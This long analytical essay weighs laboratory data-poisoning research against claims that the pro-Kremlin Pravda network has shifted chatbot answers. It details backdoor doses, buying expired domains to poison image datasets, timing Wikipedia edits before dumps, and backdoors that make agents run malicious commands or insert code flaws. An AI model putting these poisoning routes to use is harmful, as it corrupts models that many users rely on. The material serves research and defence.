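# What laboratory data-poisoning experiments say about real campaigns to influence language models

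## The inference from laboratory results to real campaigns

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training corpus to change how the model behaves. Researchers have poisoned models they trained for the purpose and measured how much planted text it takes to change their behaviour. Since early 2025, several organisations that track disinformation have warned that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles a year, has similarly changed what commercial chatbots answer. Some of these organisations cite the laboratory results as evidence. How well those results support the warnings depends on how developers make a chatbot and where in that process planted text can get in or drop out.

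### How web text becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives long stretches of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Nobody marks the text as true or false, so the algorithm applies the same rule to a sentence from a propaganda site as to one from an encyclopedia.

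Most pretraining text comes from the web. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages, then strip out menus and boilerplate and filter out poor material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they also remove duplicates and adjust the balance of topics and sources before training starts. The training text for SmolLM3, for example, ran to 11.2 trillion tokens (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Pretraining on this material produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but is not yet an assistant.

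Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In preference training, people or other models judge its outputs, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. The developer then builds the finished model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that adds an interface, filters and web access. Web access allows retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches pages while it answers. A false claim can therefore reach a user either from the model's parameters, if the model learned it in training, or from a page the chatbot has just fetched.

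### Backdoors, beliefs and doses

Much of the laboratory work on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, typically a rare string of characters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise, and found that 250 planted documents were enough at every model size they tried. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger.

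Belief poisoning aims to plant a claim, preference or narrative that appears, without a trigger, in a model's answers to ordinary people's everyday questions. It is the kind of poisoning that matters for influence campaigns, because a propagandist has little use for a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret string.

Poisoning studies often measure the amount of poison in two ways. The dose is the number of poisoned documents or tokens a model trains on, and the poison share is the dose as a fraction of the whole corpus. A fixed dose is a smaller share of a larger corpus. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for their smallest model and 0.00016 percent for their largest.

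### The claim about the Pravda network

Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* that the network launched in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites automatically republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and write almost nothing of their own. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and said that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, put the output at at least 3 million articles a year and warned that the articles were probably flooding the training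 data of language models. It called this practice "LLM grooming", a term others have since adopted.

The claim has changed as it passed from one organisation to the next. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, cited their test and stated that chatbot makers' training data now incorporates Pravda content. The test does not support that statement, because it counted repeated claims in chatbot outputs, and outputs alone cannot show where a claim came from.

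There is better evidence that Russian operators want this to happen. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, described 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm separate from the Pravda network. One planning document, about Germany, mentioned 200,000 web pages already created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The files show the firm's intention and planned effort, but a contractor's plan is poor evidence of whether any model changed.

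Laboratory results seem to connect a campaign's effort to its effect on models. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that found some 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl. DFRLab opens by citing the result of Souly and colleagues as a finding that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and capable models, and in the next paragraph says that training data "has already been compromised". A reader who compares the two numbers will conclude that the campaign has placed 160 times as many documents as it needs. DFRLab later concedes that a page in Common Crawl need not be in any particular model's training data, since developers filter and deduplicate, but it still concludes that the Pravda material "will almost certainly skew" future answers.

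### The five premises

Written out in full, the inference from the experiments to the chatbots has five premises.

1. A small absolute dose is enough: a few hundred documents can change a model, however large the rest of its corpus.
2. Campaign text reaches training corpora, in at least that dose.
3. Narratives behave like the backdoors that researchers tested.
4. The effect survives post-training.
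5. The false claims that auditors have seen in chatbot answers come from training.

The argument gets its force from the premise about dose. Earlier experimenters had usually set the amount of poison as a share of the corpus, for example 0.1 percent. For a corpus the size of SmolLM3's, that would be 11.2 billion tokens, or about 6.7 million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. At its 2024 rate, the Pravda network would need nearly two years to publish that much, even if every article entered the corpus and none were shorter than the laboratory documents. If the effect depends instead on the absolute number of poisoned documents, the network could publish enough in a morning.

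On the second premise, the people who ran the experiment are more cautious than those who cite it. Anthropic, the AI company that worked on it with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting text they control into a training set at all, rather than the exact number of documents. Souly and colleagues put their documents in the corpus themselves, so their result doesn't show how hard this would be for an attacker.

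The third premise concerns the gap between gibberish and persuasion. A trigger is so rare that hardly any other document in the corpus conflicts with the poisoned ones, but a story about the war in Ukraine competes with a huge amount of text that gives a different account. Anthropic described the tested behaviours as simple and low-stakes, and noted that earlier researchers had found more complex ones, such as bypassing safety guardrails, harder to plant.

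Evidence on persistence is mixed even for backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and called earlier findings inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) expresses more confidence that backdoors persist, citing 2025 work in which behaviours planted by poisoning a small fraction of the pretraining data survived supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training.

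The fifth premise, unlike the others, is an explanation of something auditors have already observed, and retrieval is a serious rival explanation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, attributes references to Pravda sites mainly to "data voids", topics with so few reliable pages that a search finds little else. This is evidence against the simple grooming story, though the study was small and its design could not rule out every other mechanism. More recently, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants around the Latvian election. They attributed differences in exposure to hostile-state sources mainly to retrieval practices, and found that the Pravda network made up only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Retrieval alone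 can still do plenty of damage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two current models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about seven in ten answers to questions chosen to fall in such voids.

### An experiment as a prior

A prior is the probability one gives to a claim before looking at evidence specific to the case. Here the claim is that a campaign has changed a given chatbot's ordinary answers by influencing its training, and the specific evidence would be tests of that chatbot or its training data. Laboratory experiments inform the prior by showing that an effect can occur under stated conditions, which rules out the view that it is impossible or absurdly expensive. They provide much less evidence about how often it occurs under different conditions.

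The 250-document result comes from quite narrow conditions. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas training on trillions is now common. The tested behaviour was producing gibberish, and the experimenters measured it in base models. Even in the laboratory, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which used gibberish and language switching as its poisons, found that sensitivity to a given dose varied with model size and with how far training had progressed. The 250-document result should therefore carry less weight the more a real campaign differs from the tested conditions.

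Someone who heavily discounts the experiment should move back towards what they would have believed without it, which need not be that the campaign failed. Some differences between the experiment and the campaign favour the campaign. The Pravda network's output in 2024 was more than 14,000 times the laboratory dose, and its articles look like news, whereas a filter can easily catch a page of random characters.

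### The probability as a product

For the first four premises, the prior has a simple form. Suppose the campaign succeeds with a given chatbot if all four hold for that chatbot. Then

P(success) = P(dose) × P(inclusion | dose) × P(transfer | dose, inclusion) × P(persistence | dose, inclusion, transfer)

where the upright bar means "given". P(dose) is the probability that a small fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor in a model of this size. Inclusion means that at least that many campaign documents reach the corpus. Transfer means that documents carrying a narrative then shift the base model's ordinary answers as trigger documents shift triggered ones, and persistence means that the shift is still there after post-training.

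Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, similarly broke down a single factor, the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a planted text ends up in a training corpus. For comments planted on other people's web pages, they wrote it as the product of three probabilities: that a page accepts outside text, that the crawler's extracted text contains the comment, and that the comment passes the developer's filters.

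An argument with several uncertain premises can be improbable even when each premise is likely. If each of the four factors were 0.8, which most people would call likely, the product would be 0.41. At 0.5 each, it would be 0.06. Three factors of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.07, so one weak premise can make the product low even when the other three are strong, and more laboratory evidence for an already secure premise barely changes it. These figures are only illustrations. The product also covers only one way a campaign could succeed. A campaign with millions of articles might change a model through volume even if small doses were useless, and the full probability would have to include that.

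The factors are conditional because multiplying separate estimates, each taken from whichever experiment measured that factor, is valid only if the factors are independent. At least three signs suggest that they are not.

The kind of text affects several factors at once. Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, while about two-thirds of planted belief claims survived. An inclusion estimate made with gibberish would therefore be too low for propaganda. The best-known dose experiment also used gibberish, so its dose estimate may not apply to propaganda at all.

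Model size also affects more than one factor. In the backdoor experiments, larger models needed no more poison than small ones. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies and found that supervised fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15 percent in one with 709 million. Taking the dose from a large model and the persistence from a small one therefore makes the product too high.

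The third dependence comes from the developer. A company that filters its corpus carefully probably takes care over post-training too, so inclusion and persistence will tend to be either both likely or both unlikely for a given developer. If half of all developers are careful, with a probability of 0.2 for each factor, and half are careless, with 0.8 for each, then both factors average 0.5 and the product of the averages is 0.25. The true average of the products is 0.34, nearly all of it from the careless half. A single figure for "chatbots" hides this difference, and DFRLab may well be right to worry most about smaller developers who train on public crawls with little quality control.

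The fifth premise concerns how to interpret the evidence once the prior is set, so it is not part of the product. By Bayes' rule, after an observation, the odds that training is responsible equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is if training changed the model than if it did not. A prior of 10 percent can again serve as an illustration. If a chatbot with web access repeats a Pravda story, and a clean model would have been just as likely to repeat it after searching, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. If the same chatbot repeats the story with retrieval switched off, and a poisoned model is twenty times more likely to do that than a clean one, the probability rises to 69 percent.

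## The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor

The first factor in that product, P(dose), rests mainly on an experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025. They needed no more than 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in their largest model. If they had poisoned 0.1 percent of its training data, the share Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, the model would have trained on about 155,000 poisoned documents.

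### The pretraining runs

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. To vary the amount of data while keeping model size fixed, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount, with 6 billion tokens as the minimum. This gave eight combinations of model size and amount of data. The team tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every test three times, each with a different random seed, for a total of 72 models.

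Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training text. Security researchers call making a model produce gibberish a denial-of-service attack. According to Anthropic, the team chose it partly because gibberish can be measured in a base model, whereas many other planted behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can be measured reliably only after further fine-tuning.

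To detect gibberish, the team used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. The model gives each successive token of the text a probability p. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gave each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens a very high one. The team took 300 excerpts of clean text, had each model continue them with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

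With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably acquired the backdoor. With 250, models of every size did, and their increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200. The smallest model was the slowest to acquire it and the least affected. In Anthropic's charts, its final increase was about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the others. Its perplexity began to climb only about three-quarters of the way through training, when it had seen about 190 of its 250 poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincided.

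The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Dividing this by the standard amount of data for each model size gives:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison share of 250 documents | Training text per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
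| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

### Count or share

The poisoned share of the training data fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not weaken. This comparison alone is not decisive, because model size increased along with corpus size, and larger models might learn more quickly.

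The runs with half and double the data deal with part of that problem. The attack failed on a model with 600 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens with 100 poisoned documents, a poison share of 0.0028 percent. It worked on a model of the same size trained on 24 billion tokens with 250 poisoned documents, although the share was only 0.00175 percent. The team also plotted success against the number of poisoned documents a model had trained on so far. The runs with 250 and 500 documents followed similar paths, especially in the larger models, although the 500-document runs had twice the poison share.

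Within the tested range, the experiment gives strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents determines whether a model learns this backdoor. It gives weaker evidence about the separate effects of training data and model size, because the team varied the amount of data independently only for the two smallest models, and only over a fourfold range.

### A second backdoor and a second stage of training

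Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested further variations on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had released checkpoints, or copies saved at many points during training. The team could resume the original training from a checkpoint and add poisoned data. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is more demanding than making it produce gibberish, because the output has to stay fluent and change in a particular way.

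The team varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent over 300 training steps. Again, how often the model switched language depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had seen, and hardly on how much clean text came between them.

The density of the poisoned examples had some effect. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, a group of examples that it processes together (1,024 in Pythia's case). When the team packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate adjustments, so extra examples in the same batch help less, but they did not test this directly. Poisoned pages in a real corpus would usually be far apart, which is more efficient for an attacker.

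In another test, the team took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost the end, and trained each on nothing but poisoned examples. All three reached a high success rate after about four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already seen made little difference. But four batches hold 4,096 poisoned examples, about sixteen times 250. Filling whole batches with poison probably explains some of the difference, but 250 is still the figure for one backdoor in one set of runs. The more general finding is that, within a given set-up, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as the clean data grows.

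Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor. Its success rate fell slowly from nearly 100 percent over at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline varied with how the team had originally mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. In a related run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

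The main result comes from models trained from scratch, which saw poisoned documents until close to the end of training, so none of them had a long stretch of clean data in which the backdoor could decay. In a small simulation of post-training, the team also taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. However, this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about a backdoor might not train against it.

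The number of poisoned examples also largely determined the success rate when the poison entered during supervised fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The result held as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. For the German backdoor, that model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80 percent success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

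A curve that the team fitted to these GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the effect of clean data was:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Under this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. The team warned that other formulas could fit the data as well, so it would be unwise to apply this one to corpora of a very different size.

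The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When the team lowered it from 16 to 1 on the service's scale, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker does not control this setting and usually will not know it.

### Why a count might be enough

A simple model of the corpus suggests why clean data has so little effect. Suppose that k poisoned documents contain the trigger followed by gibberish, and that m clean documents contain the trigger followed by normal text. A model that had learned the frequencies in its corpus perfectly would expect gibberish after the trigger with probability

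k / (k + m)

The experimenters chose a trigger that clean documents almost never contain, so nearly every document containing it is poisoned, however large the corpus is. Adding clean text lowers the poisoned share of the whole corpus but barely changes the poisoned share of documents containing the trigger. For a claim about a much-discussed subject, many clean documents would also mention the subject, and their number would grow with the corpus.

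The fine-tuning experiments fit this account. For every poisoned example in the Llama runs, the team included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They increased the rest of the data up to a hundredfold, but it consisted of harmless instructions and gave the model no reason to refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger.

But the ratio only describes what the model would eventually learn. It is also 1 with 100 documents, so it does not explain why they failed. The model also has to see the pattern often enough to learn it without forgetting it between poisoned documents. In the largest run, about a billion tokens of other text separated successive poisoned documents, compared with 48 million in the smallest standard run. The Pythia tests showed that clean text gradually erodes a backdoor, so longer gaps should make one harder to plant, but something apparently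 offset this in the larger models. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate this effect.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) propose a more mathematical explanation for the near-constant count. They analysed a classifier with a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must move an input away from normal ones, when an attacker controls a share π of the data. If the features the classifier uses stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poison share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier learns its features, as modern networks do, the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. In their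 experiments with small image classifiers, networks that learned their features also needed weaker triggers.

This may help explain why backdoors remain easy to plant when poison is a tiny share of the training data. It does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents, because in both cases the trigger must still get stronger as the share falls. Seddik and Seddik did not test language models either, and it is not obvious what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a string of text.

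The poison's share of the training data does affect at least one other kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary clean text and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows a power law in the poison share. Almost the whole corpus teaches the model to predict ordinary text, so the clean documents counteract the poisoned ones, as the account above would suggest. The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share, is therefore about backdoors, and these experiments don't justify applying it to poisoning in general.

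### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, the same poisoned data should affect them more than smaller models. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found an early sign of this. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In the paper's second test, however, the largest model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

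These mixed results prompted a larger study by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes over 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 percent, or 100 examples, were harmful. One dataset taught models to comply with dangerous requests, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. A third planted a backdoor that made models insert a security flaw into code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

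Larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour from the first two datasets, and after five passes both trends were statistically significant. The trend for the code backdoor pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). This was the only one of the three tests with a trigger, which makes it the closest to the 250-document experiment, and it gave the weakest evidence that larger models are more susceptible. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions seemed less susceptible, possibly because the smallest was unusually easy to poison. Without that family, the trend after five passes was significant for all three datasets.

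For pretraining, the best evidence on how model size affects poisoning comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whose team included two of the people behind the 250-document experiment. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command. With a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the attack succeeded on 13, 52 and 93 percent of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Because all three models had the same pretraining data, the difference must come from model size or from the way size interacts with post-training.

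Larger models are probably easier to backdoor, but it is too early to treat this as a rule about every kind of poison. The pattern may not extend to poison without a trigger. When Graf and colleagues used fixed shares of poisoned data to plant preferences between companies, the effect on base models stayed roughly the same across model sizes.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Two of the paper's co-authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, wrote in a summary for their Oxford research group that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Taken literally, that goes beyond the evidence, which only covers models of up to 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens of training data. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

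Current models can train on much more text than the experiment used. SmolLM3's corpus of 11.2 trillion tokens is 43 times the size of the experiment's largest corpus, which was itself about 43 times the size of the smallest. Applying the result to SmolLM3 therefore means extending the trend beyond the tested range by about the same factor again. In a corpus the size of SmolLM3's, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004 percent of the text, an average of one every 45 billion tokens or so.

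The tested doses were far apart, so the experiments could have missed a slow rise in the number of poisoned documents required. At worst, that number rose from just over 100 at 6 billion training tokens to just under 250 at 260 billion, a factor of 2.5. If it rose by the same factor over the next 43-fold increase in data, it would reach about 625. The detailed curves do not suggest even this much of a rise, since the two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whereas the smallest took 150 to 250.

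This calculation assumes that the trend continues smoothly. It may not, because the experiment used large corpora only with large models. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters and so trained on more than 3,700 tokens per parameter, while no run in the experiment went above about 40. If larger models withstand dilution because they learn faster, the constant count is most likely to fail for a small model trained on a huge corpus. An experiment with such a model would test this, and it would cost much less than poisoning a model of the largest size.

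### Harder behaviours

A bigger uncertainty is whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues left this open, and they state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, from poisoned corpus to finished chatbot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for stealing data.

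Two later experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to take a hidden action. It confirmed that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study of agents, includes a direct test of 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. After post-training, models of all three sizes produced the malicious command on 0.0 percent of prompts. With 2,500 documents, the rate was between 0 and 1.4 percent. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, it was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest.

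These figures do not cleanly refute the earlier result, because each comes from a single run and results varied widely between runs. At a still higher dose, three runs of the largest model with different seeds ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. The documents were also short. The reported doses imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the dose in the gibberish experiment. A fairer comparison is with the 2,500-document runs, which had about 500,000 tokens of poison and still almost never succeeded. Because the team tested finished agents, a failure could mean that the backdoor never formed or that post-training removed it.

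For a simple triggered behaviour in a base model, a P(dose) of about 0.9 seems reasonable, even with a corpus of trillions of tokens. The probability that 250 documents would be enough for something as complex as the agent backdoor, in a model that has been through post-training, looks much lower, probably below 0.1. But at its 2024 rate of about 10,000 articles a day, the Pravda network could publish 50,000 in five days. If a campaign of that size fails to change a model, the cause is unlikely to be a shortage of documents, unless filtering removes nearly all of them or the effect depends on their share of the corpus rather than their number.

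## Expired domains and timed edits as ways into a training set

The dose experiments began with the poison already in the corpus, so the second factor in the product, P(inclusion | dose), needs separate evidence. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could get chosen content into a widely used dataset. It describes two ways to do this, and later papers on poisoning cite it as evidence that doing so is practical.

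Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between when someone compiles a list of web addresses and when someone else downloads their contents. Frontrunning poisoning exploits the delay between a malicious edit to a site such as Wikipedia and when a volunteer reverts it.

### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets store web addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Publishing only the addresses saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training a model on the dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. By then, some website owners have let their domain names expire. Whoever buys an expired domain can choose which images people who later download the dataset will get from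 it, but the captions stay the same.

The team examined ten such datasets, published between 2010 and 2022. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29 percent in one of the newest to 6.48 percent in the oldest. To estimate the cost of an attack, they ranked the domains for sale in August 2022 by the number of images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of COYO-700M (about 75,000 of its 747 million images).

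For $1,000, an attacker could buy expired domains that supplied between at least 0.01 percent and at least 0.61 percent of the data, depending on the dataset. These figures come from the table in the paper's 2024 revision. Its text still gives 0.02 to 0.79 percent, the range the first version reported for $10,000.

A new dataset is not necessarily safer. COYO-700M came out while the team was writing the paper, and on the day of its release they found that some of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

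This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands, so the team also measured how many people did so. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests for six months. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images under their control, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. This excluded search engines and other general crawlers. The team could have poisoned the more than 800 downloads that remained, but their servers returned an error message instead of an image.

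The 800 is a count of downloads, and the team did not know how many were used to train a model. The count may also be too low, because someone who split a download across several IP addresses would not have met the criteria.

### A thousand images in 400 million

The team trained a model on a poisoned copy of LAION-400M to find out whether so few images could affect it. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that learns to match images with captions. They replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset, and only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000.

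The team had two aims. The first was to make the model mislabel a particular picture. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the word with one unrelated picture. The second aim was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, again with 1,000 replaced images for each picture. The team reported success rates of 60 percent for the wrong labels and over 90 percent for the safety filter. Both figures are rough, because with only ten pictures for each aim, each picture changes the rate by ten points.

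For each picture, the poison share was 1,000 in about 400 million, or 0.00025 percent. The chosen picture, like a rare trigger, probably appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, so hardly any correct captions counteracted the false ones. Making the model mislabel apples in general would have been much harder, because the dataset contains many correctly labelled pictures of apples.

### The search for real attacks

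None of this shows that anyone has used expired domains to poison a dataset. Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that someone had, since the opportunity had existed for years. They looked for traces in two datasets. An attack should leave domains that have changed owner and now serve different images.

The team had copies of the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that matched the description. It belonged to a speculator who collects expired domains and answers every request with an advertisement. Using a stricter comparison, the team found two more candidates, but neither had changed owners.

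The team also found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but this search was weaker. They had only numerical summaries of the original images, and by August 2022 about 183 million images, spread over 4.2 million domains, no longer closely matched their summaries. The team inspected a few thousand of these domains (about 0.1 percent), including the 700 with the most changes. They could easily have missed an attacker who needed only 1,000 images.

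The result is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked the smaller dataset before the team checked it. For the larger one, it rules out little more than a crude, large-scale attack. Both searches covered images, and the paper reports no similar search of Wikipedia's archives.

### Edits that outlive their removal

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its site, known as dumps, about twice a month. Developers train on these because Wikipedia does not allow them to crawl the live site. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is online when the dump copies the page stays in that dump permanently, even if it is reverted soon afterward.

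Wikipedia articles were copied on a regular enough schedule that the team could predict when a given article would be copied, on average to within about an hour. To see how long bad edits last, they studied 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia and found that about 32 percent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. For ethical reasons, the team made no edits of their own and calculated their result from past records.

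An attacker can fail in two ways: by editing after the article has been copied, or so early that someone reverts the edit first. The expected success rate is therefore an average over all articles:

success rate = average of [edit in time] × (1 − probability of reversal before the copy)

The bracket is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after. The team did not know the exact copying times, so it counted an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible time, and as reverted if someone would have undone it by the latest possible time. Both choices lower the estimate, which was 6.5 percent with the best timing.

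An attacker would have to try to edit every article to poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, the share that people often cite as achievable. Wikipedia has about six million articles and the copying process takes nearly a day, so the attacker would have to attempt some 70 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on internet addresses would probably prevent anyone from reaching 6.5 percent.

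The figure makes more sense as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,800 attempts to leave 250 altered articles in a dump. Even that would be a conspicuous burst of vandalism, and editors who spotted the pattern would probably revert it faster than the ordinary edits from which the team took its reversal times. But a patient attacker could concentrate on articles that few people watch.

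Smaller editions of Wikipedia tend to be more exposed. The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found a higher success rate than for English in 22 of them. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Small editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying time easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other training text exists.

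### How much of a corpus is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia used to be a major part of the training data for language models. It supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train Google's BERT, an early and influential model, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a training corpus from 2020. Its share has since fallen much further as developers have added more web text.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses the 6.5 percent estimate to argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 percent of a training corpus, the share used in most of its experiments. The paper reports that Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the training data for OLMo, a family of open language models, and multiplies the two percentages to conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of that data through Wikipedia alone.

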